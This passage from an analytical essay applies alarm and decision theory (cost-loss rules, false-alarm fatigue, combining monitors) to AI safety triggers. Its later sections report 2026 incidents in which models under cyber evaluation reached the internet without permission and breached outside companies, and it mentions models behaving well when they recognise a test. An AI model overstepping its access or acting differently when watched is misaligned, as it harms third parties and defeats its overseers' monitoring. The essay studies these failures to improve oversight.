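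On its own, the guardrail is an ordinary alarm, since it lets an answer through unless the predicted harm is too high. It belongs to the fourth view because Bengio and colleagues also argue in advance that the Predictor can be trusted. Dangerous answers would get past the guardrail only if the Predictor underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor if certain assumptions hold, including that dangerous Predictors are rare among the possible ones.

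The proof does not cover misuse of the system or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The Predictor could therefore overlook a hazard that rarely appears in its data. The method for preparing that data is still only a list of requirements, so the proof is about a design rather than a working system.

### How small risks add up

A limit on the risk of each answer does not limit the total risk. If a system makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is

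1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

| Number of decisions | Chance of at least one harm at 1 in 100,000 each | Risk per decision that keeps the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in 100 million |

A widely used model could make a million decisions very quickly, so an apparently strict limit on each one may provide little protection overall.

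The decisions may not be independent. If one flaw in the guardrail affects many answers, the chance of at least one harm is lower, but harms are more likely to occur together. The expected number of harms over 10,000 decisions is 0.1 either way. Answers that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination, for example if someone planning an attack splits the plan into innocent-looking questions.

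Designers therefore also need a limit for the whole system. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if the probability that its use behind the guardrail would cause harm is above a system-level threshold. Safety cases need a system-wide limit too. If 100 releases each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is again 9.5%. Regulators who accepted 0.1% for each release would also have to consider how many releases to allow.

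### What changes when evidence is missing

A safety case is a judgement and can be wrong. Reviewers may accept a dangerous system, which is a miss, or reject a harmless one, which does the same harm as a false alarm.

An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would focus on how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend using both. An independent team would write the risk case, and evaluators would weigh it against the safety case, as in a trial. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking after a system is approved and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case.

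The fourth view differs from an alarm mainly in how it treats unclear evidence. Suppose reviewers examine 100 models, 10 of which would cause serious harm if released.

| What the evidence suggests | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | 5 | 0 |
| The model is safe | 1 | 59 |
| Unclear | 4 | 31 |

A developer that waits for an alarm holds back only the first 5 models and releases 95, including 5 dangerous ones. A developer that requires evidence of safety releases 60, including 1 dangerous model that looked safe. Requiring evidence therefore stops 4 more dangerous models but also holds back 31 more harmless ones.

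Of the 35 unclear models, 4 (about 11%) are dangerous. By the cost-loss rule, holding back the unclear models is worthwhile if the loss from delay is less than about 11% of the loss from a dangerous release. Supporters of the fourth view therefore still need a rough estimate of how often a model with missing evidence is dangerous, and of the loss from delay. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule already treats unclear cases this way for the hazards on its list. The fourth view extends this caution to hazards that nobody has listed.

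The requirement is hardest to defend when the missing evidence can only come from using the model. OpenAI discovered the new failures in its long-running model because employees were using it, and concluded that this experience supported releasing models gradually and learning from each stage. If a developer had to rule out every such failure before anyone used a model, the model might never be used. Reviewing each stage separately reduces the problem, because limited use by employees can provide evidence for or against a wider release. But the developer still has to justify that first limited use with tests that may miss the same failures.

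## How costly false alarms are compared with misses

Each of the four views depends on an assumption about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. In the simplest cost-loss rule, a precaution costs C, fully prevents a loss of L, and is worth taking when the probability of harm is above C/L. But few precautions in AI fully prevent the loss, and nobody has a reliable figure for L when the harm could be catastrophic.

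### When a precaution only partly works

Suppose a precaution prevents only a share e of the loss. If the probability of harm is q, acting costs C + q(1 − e)L on average, and not acting costs qL. Acting is therefore cheaper when

q > C/(eL).

In the earlier example, the precaution cost 2, the loss was 100 and about 15% of alarms were correct. The action threshold is 2% if the precaution prevents the whole loss, 4% if it prevents half and 20% if it prevents only a tenth, so the alarm is worth heeding in the first two cases but not the third. When the prevented loss, eL, is smaller than the cost of the precaution, C, the precaution isn't worth taking even if harm is certain.

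*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a medical example. A drug cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth, but causes an equally harmful side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of patients. It is worth taking only if the patient's risk is above 10%, because at 10% the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by 1 percentage point, which only matches the risk of the side effect. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

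A precaution in AI can also cause the same kind of harm it prevents. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interfere with network defense, so a safeguard against cyberattacks could leave some networks more exposed to attack.

Precautions vary a lot in effectiveness. Anterola and colleagues estimate, for example, that restricting a model to vetted users prevents far more harm than safety filters do. Effectiveness also depends on what competitors do. If a developer withholds a model and a rival releases a similar one a month later, withholding it may have done little more than give defenders a month to prepare.

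### When the loss could be extreme

If L is uncertain, the rule uses its average, and a small chance of an enormous loss can account for most of that average. If the loss is 100 in 99% of cases and 1 million in the other 1%, the average is about 10,100, so a fully effective precaution that costs 2 has an action threshold of about 0.02%. In the earlier example, the chance of harm was about 0.1% even when the alarm was silent, so the rule would require precautions in all 1,000 cases, whether or not the alarm sounded.

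This result depends almost entirely on the 1% chance of the extreme loss. Someone who puts that chance at 0.1% gets a threshold of about 0.18%, and should act only when the alarm sounds. Few people could say with confidence which figure is right for AI.

One reply is to use a milder response when harm is less likely. Suppose monitoring costs 1 and prevents half the loss, while a pause costs 10 and prevents 90% of it. With a loss of 100, monitoring is worthwhile above a 2% chance of harm. The pause costs 9 more than monitoring and prevents another 40% of the loss, so it is worthwhile only above 9/40, or 22.5%. With the average loss of 10,100, these thresholds fall to about 0.02% and 0.22%. The rule would still require constant action, but a developer would monitor all the time, at a tenth of the cost of pausing, and pause only when the alarm sounded.

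Another reply is to cap the number of alarms. A developer might pause only the 5% of its projects with the highest estimated risk. It then needs only to rank the risks, not to choose a value for L, but the cap still implies one. If the least risky project it pauses has a 10% chance of harm, the developer is behaving as if L were about 111 (10 divided by 90% of 10%). A strict cap is also dangerous because hazards don't arrive evenly. A developer that used up its pauses in March might have none left for a worse hazard in April. It would be safer to treat reaching the cap as a signal to check the predictor, while still responding to alarms.

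The third reply is to set a separate limit for irreversible harm. A developer could refuse any step with more than, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an irreversible catastrophe, however valuable the step, and use the cost-loss rule for everything else. That rule minimises average cost over many occasions, which makes sense for a town that grits its roads every winter. The argument for it is much weaker if one bad outcome would prevent any later occasions. Richardson extends the rule by replacing money with *utility*, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the user.

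A separate limit doesn't remove the disagreement, because someone has to choose it and estimate very small probabilities. Even a test with a thousand runs can't show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000. But people can agree on the limit before they know which model it will stop, as they can with a capability threshold.

### The best predictor depends on the user

Weather forecasters measure the usefulness of a forecast by its *relative economic value*. Richardson defines this as the saving a user makes by following the forecast, divided by the saving from a perfect forecast. Both savings are relative to the better of two simple policies, always acting and never acting. A value of 100% is perfect, zero means the forecast is no better than that simple policy, and a negative value means it is worse.

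This measure can settle the choice between the strict and loose landslide rules for Seattle. If precautions are fully effective, the values are:

| Cost of precautions as a share of the loss | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 81% |
| 5% | 67% | 72% |
| 10% | 63% | 48% |
| 20% | 52% | −9% |

The loose rule is better when the ratio is below about 6.4%, and the strict rule is better above that. At a ratio of 20%, a railway that followed the loose rule would do worse than one that took no precautions.

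A single overall score can hide how useful a predictor is to some users. The Brier skill score, a common score for probability forecasts, equals a forecast's average value to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a result Richardson credits partly to earlier work by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Forecasts of heavy rain five days ahead scored only 0.06 on this measure, yet they gave some users with low ratios about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. The score was low because most of the evenly spread users had ratios too high to benefit from warnings of such a rare event. If misses in AI are far worse than false alarms, a predictor with a poor overall score may still be worth using.

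Medicine has a similar method, *decision-curve analysis*, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. It starts with the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor and patient would choose to act. If they would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer but not below, they are treating a missed cancer as 9 times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, because a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9. The *net benefit* of a test is then

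true positives per patient − false positives per patient × p/(1 − p),

where p is the threshold.

Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for aggressive prostate cancer that catches 40% of cancers and has a false alarm rate of 10%. One man in ten has the cancer. At a 10% threshold, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, equivalent to finding 3 cancers per 100 men without any unnecessary biopsies. Giving every man a biopsy has a net benefit of zero. At a 5% threshold, the test's net benefit is about 0.035 and the net benefit of giving every man a biopsy is 0.053, so patients who are very worried about cancer should skip the test and have the biopsy.

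The same thing happens with real predictors. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) discusses two prostate cancer models, one clearly better than the other at telling which men had cancer. Neither was better than giving every man a biopsy unless the risk threshold for a biopsy was above 30%, and few men would wait for a risk that high.

They also warn against requiring a statistically significant advantage before using a predictor. In their example, a model tested on 600 patients would spare 9 men in 100 a biopsy, but the study would need four or five times as many patients to have a reasonable chance of showing a significant benefit. Doctors still have to decide whether to do a biopsy, so they should use the option that looks best now and gather more evidence if the uncertainty is large. An AI developer with ten test runs is in a similar position, and choosing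 to carry on as before until the evidence is conclusive can do more harm than acting on the predictor now.

Doctors can at least agree on a reasonable range of thresholds, which the 2023 paper puts at 5% to 25% for these biopsies. Developers have no agreed range for withholding a model, so two developers could reasonably prefer different alarms based on the same test results.

### Whether false alarms wear out the response

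The calculations so far assume that people obey every alarm. False alarms may make them less willing to do so, which is known as the *cry wolf effect*.

Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied US tornado casualties from 1986 onwards in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They found that a tornado was more likely to kill people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning. Simmons sees merit in the change, which reduces false alarms but causes forecasters to miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

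Other research on tornado warnings found that false alarms had little effect on people's response. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) report four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. Residents didn't know how often their local warnings were false, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to the paper.

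One study used survey answers, which may not match what people do when a tornado approaches. The other used casualties, which are a more direct measure of harm, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier there.

An experiment can separate these causes. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked students to manage road salting over 60 winter nights and analysed the results of 354 students. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the action threshold was a 20% probability of freezing. Most students received advice from a computer aid, which recommended salting at a different probability for each group. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

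| Aid advises salting at | Nights with advice to salt | Share of that advice that was false | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares the students' choices with those of a control group that saw only the temperature forecast, and a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference. Trust rose as false alarms fell, but compliance did not keep rising. Although students trusted the 40% aid most, they followed it least, perhaps because it missed so many freezing nights. Designers who measure only trust could therefore choose the wrong threshold.

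LeClerc also found that, among students who received only advice, those with the 30% aid did not comply significantly more or make significantly better decisions than those with the 20% aid. Adding the probability of freezing to the 20% aid's advice raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a night from about $1,050 to $991. Following that aid perfectly would have cost $920. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports the same conclusions. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a separate experiment, also found that flat recommendations are more vulnerable to the cry wolf effect than probabilities are.

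The participants were students playing for small prizes, and the share of false advice ranged only from 53% to 68%. An AI monitor that looks for rare hazards could easily raise 99 false alarms for every true one, and the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to so many.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, of which 187 per bed per day were audible. Nurses with research training checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even true alarms often needed no response, since 93% of the 168 genuine episodes of one dangerous rhythm ended too quickly to need treatment.

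*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency of staff who hear too many alarms to respond late or not at all. Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* describes research in which 38 nurses were filmed caring for 100 children. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, and the nurses' median response time, adjusted for other factors, was 10.4 minutes. But HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that they responded to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. They seem to have learned which alarms mattered rather than ignoring all of them. Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of a shift, so tiredness may explain part of the delay. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues wrote in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015) that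 little empirical data supported the existence of alarm fatigue in hospitals.

False alarms probably weaken people's response to later alarms in some settings, but nobody has a general figure for how much. The safest lesson for AI is to make serious alarms easy to distinguish from minor ones and to state a probability with each.

### How a more sensitive alarm can prevent less harm

Even a moderate loss of trust can change which of two alarm rules prevents more harm. Suppose there are 10 real hazards, and obeying an alarm always prevents the harm. A sensitive rule has a hit rate of 95%, but people obey it only half the time because it sounds so often. It prevents 10 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 4.75 harms. A stricter rule has a hit rate of 80%, and people obey it 90% of the time, so it prevents 10 × 0.80 × 0.9 = 7.2. The sensitive rule would prevent more harm only if people obeyed it more than about 76%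 of the time.

To add the cost of precautions, suppose there are also 990 harmless cases, with false alarm rates of 8% for the sensitive rule and 3% for the strict one. Each precaution again costs 2, and each loss is 100.

| | Total cost if people obey every alarm | Total cost at the assumed rates of obedience |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive rule** | 227 | 614 |
| **Strict rule** | 275 | 348 |

The sensitive rule does better on test data but much worse in use, so a developer that compared the two rules using test data alone would choose the wrong one.

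The example assumes that people ignore true and false alarms equally often. If they can tell which are serious, as the nurses apparently could, they will ignore fewer of the sensitive rule's true alarms. A developer can also make action the default, so that a pause does not depend on anyone believing the alert. OpenAI does this with its 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alert. But staff who have seen hundreds of false alerts may dismiss the next one too quickly.

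### Who pays for each error

The burden of most false alarms falls on the developer as delay, extra computing and lost sales. According to Help Net Security, the stricter security that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. Many Astra projects stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work had priority but still had to be moved, so precautions can also delay the research meant to make models safer.

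OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so monitoring a training run that uses $10 million of computing would cost $2 million. Suppose an incident would do $500 million of damage and monitoring would prevent 80% of it. By the rule, monitoring is worthwhile when the chance of an incident is above 2/(0.8 × 500), or 0.5%. The damage and effectiveness figures are invented, but even fairly expensive monitoring can be worthwhile when an incident is unlikely. A long pause in a much larger run would be worthwhile only at a far higher probability.

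False alarms also hurt users, who wait longer for a withheld model and can't do legitimate work when a safeguard wrongly blocks their requests. Blocking network defenders is especially serious because it can also harm the people they protect.

The cost of a miss falls largely on others, such as a hospital whose network an attacker shuts down. Brundage and colleagues observe that people outside AI companies bear the risks of systems they have little ability to scrutinise or contest. This gives the developer a reason to set its threshold too high. If it pays a share a of the cost of a precaution and a share b of the loss, its own action threshold is

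aC/(beL).

Suppose a precaution costs 2 and fully prevents a loss of 100. For society as a whole, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 2%. For a developer that pays half the cost of the precaution and 5% of the loss, it is worth taking only above 20%. The developer would ignore an alarm that was right 15% of the time, even though society would be better off if it acted.

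Legal liability would raise b, as would insurance if premiums rose with the risk. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require the developers they buy from to carry explicit coverage for AI risks. A regulator that is blamed for every disaster, but not for useful products that never appear, has a reason to make the opposite error and set the threshold too low.

### What the four views assume

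Supporters of acting on capability assume that a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Karnofsky builds this assumption into his criteria by choosing capabilities that could cause tens of billions of dollars in damage or more. If a safeguard costs $1 billion and halves the risk of a $100 billion loss, it is worth using when that loss is more than 2% likely, so a developer can justify acting on a capability it "cannot rule out". The assumption is much less safe for a precaution that halves the same risk but costs $20 billion, because the loss would have to be more than 40% likely to justify it.

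On the second view, there is no single ratio. The loss depends on who can use the model, and the cost depends on the precaution, so the developer should estimate both for each form of release.

Narayanan and Kapoor count the harm of restrictions, such as the loss of useful defensive tools, as a large part of C. Their case for waiting is strongest when society can recover from the first incidents and respond well to them. They still favour cheap preparations before any harm occurs, which fits the graded version of the rule.

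People who require evidence of safety before release assume that a delay does much less harm than a dangerous release. In the earlier example of the unclear models, it would have to do less than about 11% as much. This assumption is plausible when the release could cause a catastrophe and the delay would last a few weeks. It is much less plausible if the missing evidence would take years to collect, or if society could repair the worst likely harm.

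## Whether the enabling condition can be watched

A trigger rule can respond to the capability alone, or it can also require an indicator that the enabling condition is present. Requiring both produces far fewer alarms, but it works only if someone reads the condition correctly. Companies may choose either approach. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in 2024, allow thresholds based on capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the context in which a model is deployed.

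### One indicator or two

Suppose 30% of the cases a developer examines involve a dangerous capability and 10% involve the enabling condition, and the two occur independently. Harm requires both, so 3% of cases are real hazards. The capability test has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The condition test has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The two tests' errors are independent.

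A rule that uses only the capability test fires in this share of cases:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

The first test alone fires in 41% of cases and misses 10% of the real hazards, which is 0.3% of all cases. The condition test fires in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of cases. A rule that requires both tests to fire therefore raises an alarm in 0.41 × 0.17, or about 7%, of cases. That rule catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the real hazards and misses 28%, which is 0.84% of all cases.

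If acting costs C and fully prevents a loss of L, the average costs per case are:

- capability alone: 0.41C + 0.003L
- both: 0.0697C + 0.0084L

They are equal when 0.3403C = 0.0054L, or L ≈ 63C. Acting on the capability is better than waiting for both indicators when L is above this value, and worse when L is below it.

The two rules differ only when the capability test fires and the condition test does not. This happens in 34% of cases, and about 1.6% of those (one in 63) are real hazards. So choosing between the rules means deciding whether a 1.6% chance of harm justifies a precaution.

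An alarm that waits for the condition also tends to come later. If the delay means it can prevent only 80% of the harm, the rule that requires both loses another 0.2 × 0.72 × 0.03 = 0.0043 of L per case. Its average cost rises to 0.0697C + 0.0127L, and the switch comes when L is about 35 times C instead of 63 times.

A developer with both tests has other options too. It could act on the condition alone, or whenever either test fires. If every action fully prevents the loss, the rules compare as follows:

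| Rule | Share of cases in which it fires | Real hazards missed | Cheapest when L is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7% | 28% | 3.2 to 42 times C |
| Condition alone | 17% | 20% | 42 to 63 times C |
| Capability alone | 41% | 10% | never |
| Either | 51% | 2% | 63 to 816 times C |

If the loss is below 3.2 times C, it is best never to act, and if it is above 816 times C, it is best always to act. A case where only the condition test is positive is more likely to be a hazard (2.4%) than a case where only the capability test is positive (1.6%). A developer that thinks the loss is large enough to act on a positive capability test alone should therefore also act on a positive condition test alone.

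Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) note a general result of this kind for medical testing in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. With two informative yes-or-no tests for a disease, the only efficient rules are to require both tests to be positive, to accept a positive from either, or to use one particular test alone. Which test that is depends on the error rates. With a better capability test or a worse condition test, capability alone could be the single-test rule in the table.

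### When both readings are wrong together

The example assumes that the two tests err independently. If their errors tend to occur together, the chance that both tests fire is the product of their separate rates plus a *covariance*, which measures how much they vary together. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a paper on tests for a disease of sheep, uses this correction.

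Take the cases in which neither the capability nor the condition is present. With independent errors, both tests fire in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the covariance is

0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.036,

and both tests fire in 5.6% of these cases, almost three times as many. The worst possible figure is 10%, because both tests cannot fire more often than the condition test does.

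Correlation has the opposite effect on misses. Tests that tend to miss the same hazards also tend to catch the same ones, so with a correlation of 0.3 the "both" rule catches 75.6% of hazards instead of 72%. The "either" rule misses 5.6% instead of 2%, because it relies on one test to catch what the other misses. A developer that adds a second monitor as a backup should therefore worry most about hazards that both monitors might miss, such as a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

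The capability and the condition can be correlated. Developers may give their most capable models more tools and wider network access, and a strong enough model may open a route itself, as OpenAI's models did. Suppose the condition is present in 30% of cases with the capability, instead of 10%, and nothing else changes. Among cases where only the capability test fires, the share of real hazards rises from 1.6% to 5.4%. Acting on the capability alone then has a lower expected loss than waiting for both once L is about 19 times C. The case for waiting is therefore weakest for models that can open the route themselves.

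### Weighing the evidence instead of requiring all of it

A strict rule throws away information. It treats a barely negative reading in the same way as a strongly negative one, and a single negative can overrule any number of positives. In 1986, Z. Chair and Pramod Varshney worked out the best way to combine yes-or-no reports from several sensors that look for the same thing. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, describe the solution as a weighted sum, with weights that depend on each sensor's hit rate h and false alarm rate f:

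- if the sensor fires, add log(h/f)
- if it stays silent, add log[(1 − h)/(1 − f)], which is negative for any useful sensor

The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. A sensor that rarely gives false alarms adds a lot when it fires, and one that rarely misses subtracts a lot when it stays silent.

Böttcher and colleagues give an example with three rapid tests for Covid-19. The tests catch 74.8%, 68.1% and 68.7% of infections, and the third had a median false alarm rate of zero. If the errors are independent, a rule that requires all three to be positive catches only 35% of infections. Under one of the efficient rules they find, a person counts as infected if the third test is positive or if both of the first two are. This is the same as giving the third test two points and the others one point each, and requiring two points. The rule catches about 85% of infections, with a false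 alarm rate of around 0.003%. The true false alarm rate is probably higher, since the third test's could be as high as 2% and tests of the same type may share errors.

Thomopoulos and colleagues prove that two identical yes-or-no sensors cannot achieve a higher hit rate than one at the same false alarm rate, but that three can. In their example, four sensors each have a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Sounding the alarm when at least two fire gives a hit rate of 99.95% and a false alarm rate of 1.4%. Requiring all four to fire would cut the hit rate to 81%. If the sensors sent their raw measurements instead of a yes or no, the false alarm rate could fall to 0.1% with almost the same hit rate. Developers lose this kind of detail when they record only whether a model passed or failed a test.

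In AI, the obvious use for a weighted sum is to judge whether the condition is present. Suppose a developer has two indicators of whether a test environment is connected to the internet. One is the written record of how engineers set it up, which shows 60% of open connections and wrongly shows one in 5% of closed environments. The other is a live check from inside the environment, with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%. Before any reading, the chance of an open connection is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the record shows a closed environment but the live check finds a connection, the odds become

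1/9 × (0.95/0.02) × (0.40/0.95) ≈ 2.2,

which is a probability of 69%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into Chair and Varshney's sum. A rule that needed both indicators to agree would do nothing.

A developer should not trade off the capability against the condition in this way, because harm requires both. An open connection cannot make up for a capability that is certainly absent. The developer should weigh the evidence for each separately, then multiply the two probabilities if it has reason to think they are independent. But the product covers only one route to harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) objects to multiplying capability, autonomy and access into one universal formula, because different routes need different things. For instance, a criminal can do severe harm with a model that has little autonomy, so watching only the network would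 miss that route.

A weighted sum also requires more knowledge than a strict rule. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) state in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* that Chair and Varshney's rule is the best way to combine yes-or-no reports when the errors are independent and the designer knows each sensor's error rates. If two sensors share a fault, the sum counts the same evidence twice. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the rule to correlated reports, but the designer must also know the correlations. Few AI developers know any of these numbers for their monitors. Outsiders can also check a strict published rule more easily than a set of weights, which a company might adjust after seeing the result.

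### Prepare on the first signal, act on the second

A developer can do the slow work that causes little disruption when the capability appears, and save the more disruptive measures until the enabling condition appears too.

US weather forecasters issue two kinds of tornado alert. A *watch* means conditions favour tornadoes over a wide area, so people should check their shelter and follow the news. A *warning* means someone has seen a tornado or radar has indicated one, and people in its path should take cover at once. False watches do little harm because people have to do so little in response. If forecasters told everyone in the watch area to shelter for hours, people would soon object.

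The worked example shows when preparation is worthwhile. Suppose the loss is 50 times C, and an alarm that requires both indicators comes so late that acting on it prevents at most 80% of the harm. Preparing whenever the capability test fires costs a tenth of C and makes the later action fully effective.

| Policy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|
| Act fully on the capability | 0.56C |
| Wait for both, without preparing | 0.71C |
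| Prepare on the capability, act on both | 0.53C |

The two-step policy costs the least of the three, though it still misses 28% of hazards. If L were more than about 55 times C, it would be better to act fully as soon as the capability appeared. Preparation is worthwhile here as long as it costs less than about 1% of L. For an AI developer, preparation might include building a way to cut off access quickly, training staff to use it and agreeing in advance who may give the order.

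Testing in two steps can also save effort. Böttcher and colleagues show that when the overall result is positive only if both tests are, giving the second test only to people who were positive on the first is as accurate as giving everyone both. In the worked example, a developer that checks the condition only after a positive capability test runs 1,410 tests per 1,000 cases instead of 2,000. If the condition test takes weeks, though, the developer should run both tests at the same time.

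The Red Cross and Red Crescent use a similar system, called *forecast-based financing*, to release aid money before a disaster. PreventionWeb's *Financing the forecast-based early action protocols* describes plans that set the trigger, the action and the funding in advance, so that nobody has to raise money or argue about what to do after the forecast arrives. The Red Cross already knows which people are exposed, and the forecast provides the missing information about the enabling condition.

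To choose a trigger, planners first have to decide how bad an event must be. PreventionWeb's *Trigger for early action* sets out the method that the German Red Cross used in Bangladesh:

1. Review the available information.
2. Define the danger level, the point at which an event does serious damage.
3. Assess how accurate the forecasts are.
4. Draw up a menu of possible triggers and choose one.

The order of the steps matters because the danger level depends on what people can withstand, while the trigger depends on both that and how often the forecast is wrong. A developer that goes straight to a test score skips the second and third steps.

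In June 2018, a level 4 warning of extreme snowfall from Peru's national weather service triggered the Peruvian Red Cross's plan. The Red Cross acted before heavy snow hit the provinces of Arequipa and Puno, where it did severe damage in several communities. The warning was correct, but one event is not enough to estimate how often such warnings are false.

Better evidence of results comes from Mongolia, where severe winters (*dzuds*) can kill large numbers of livestock. The Red Cross gave herders a single cash grant and a veterinary kit. Deaths fell and more young survived among some, but not all, types of animal. Herders who reported getting the help early also did better. They may have differed from the other herders in other ways, but the result fits the idea that a precaution loses value as it is delayed.

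A plan needs resources set aside to carry it out. GPPi, a research institute that evaluated the German foreign ministry's support for this kind of aid, found that funding for developing plans was often only weakly linked to funding for action when a trigger fires. An AI developer could make the same mistake by funding tests and written thresholds without setting aside the staff and computing power that the response would need.

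### The condition that developers misread in 2026

The breaches during AI tests in 2026 show how a rule that needs both indicators can fail. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to take the capability seriously because they were testing it, but they thought the tests had no route to outside systems.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the misunderstanding about internet access was between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the evaluations with it. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after learning of OpenAI's breach. It found signs of possible internet access and suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day, and it had identified all three incidents by the next day.

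The rule "stop if the model can break into networks and the environment is connected" would not have triggered from April to July, because Anthropic believed that the environment was not connected. It would have triggered on 23 July, when Anthropic knew that it was. The connection was quite easy to observe, but it went unnoticed for about three months because nobody looked in the right place.

OpenAI's case is different, because some of its staff had signs that the route was open. OpenAI ran the models in isolated virtual computers and disabled internet access for some tasks. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the June alert to agents using an improvised message board and decided the evaluation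 did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

If OpenAI had used a rule based on observed connections, it could have triggered an alarm in May, but a rule based on the environment's intended design would not have. Stopping that evaluation might not have prevented the breach, since the same weakness could have affected other runs. The published account concentrates on the warnings that turned out to matter. Without knowing how many similar alerts turned out not to matter, nobody can calculate how many false alarms a rule based on observed connections would have raised.

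Simon Blanchette and Emmanuelle Vaast, management researchers at McGill University, draw a similar lesson in Down To Earth. They argue that when assumptions about what an agent could reach did not hold, problems emerged quickly at OpenAI, at Anthropic, and at Meta, which disclosed a similar incident. They want developers to write those assumptions down and ask what would show that one had stopped being true while there was still time to step in.

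In the worked example, if the hit rate of the condition test falls from 80% to 40%, the rule that requires both the capability and the condition misses 64% of hazards. Acting on the capability alone then becomes the better choice once L is about 22 times C, rather than 63 times. If the "test" is only a belief that the route is closed, both the test and the whole rule miss every hazard when that belief is wrong.

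Developers can do better by measuring the condition directly. They can check from inside the environment for outside connections before and during every run, and treat a failed or missing check as a sign that the route may be open. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the breach can also supply these readings.

A tester can measure the hit rate of these checks by deliberately connecting a harmless system and seeing whether the alarm sounds. Measuring the hit rate is much harder for most dangerous capabilities. If the alarm sounds in all 20 of 20 drills, its hit rate is probably at least 83%. The drills cover only the kinds of connection the tester thought of, so a model that finds a new one could still go unnoticed. If a model might do that, it is safer to act on the capability itself.

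### Conditions that can be reversed and conditions that cannot

Even if the developer can monitor the condition perfectly, doing so is useful only if it can still act on what it finds. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI could do this because it still held the model, but it could not have done the same with copies on other people's computers.

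| Enabling condition | Can the developer see it? | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Network access during a test | Yes, with direct checks | Yes, at once |
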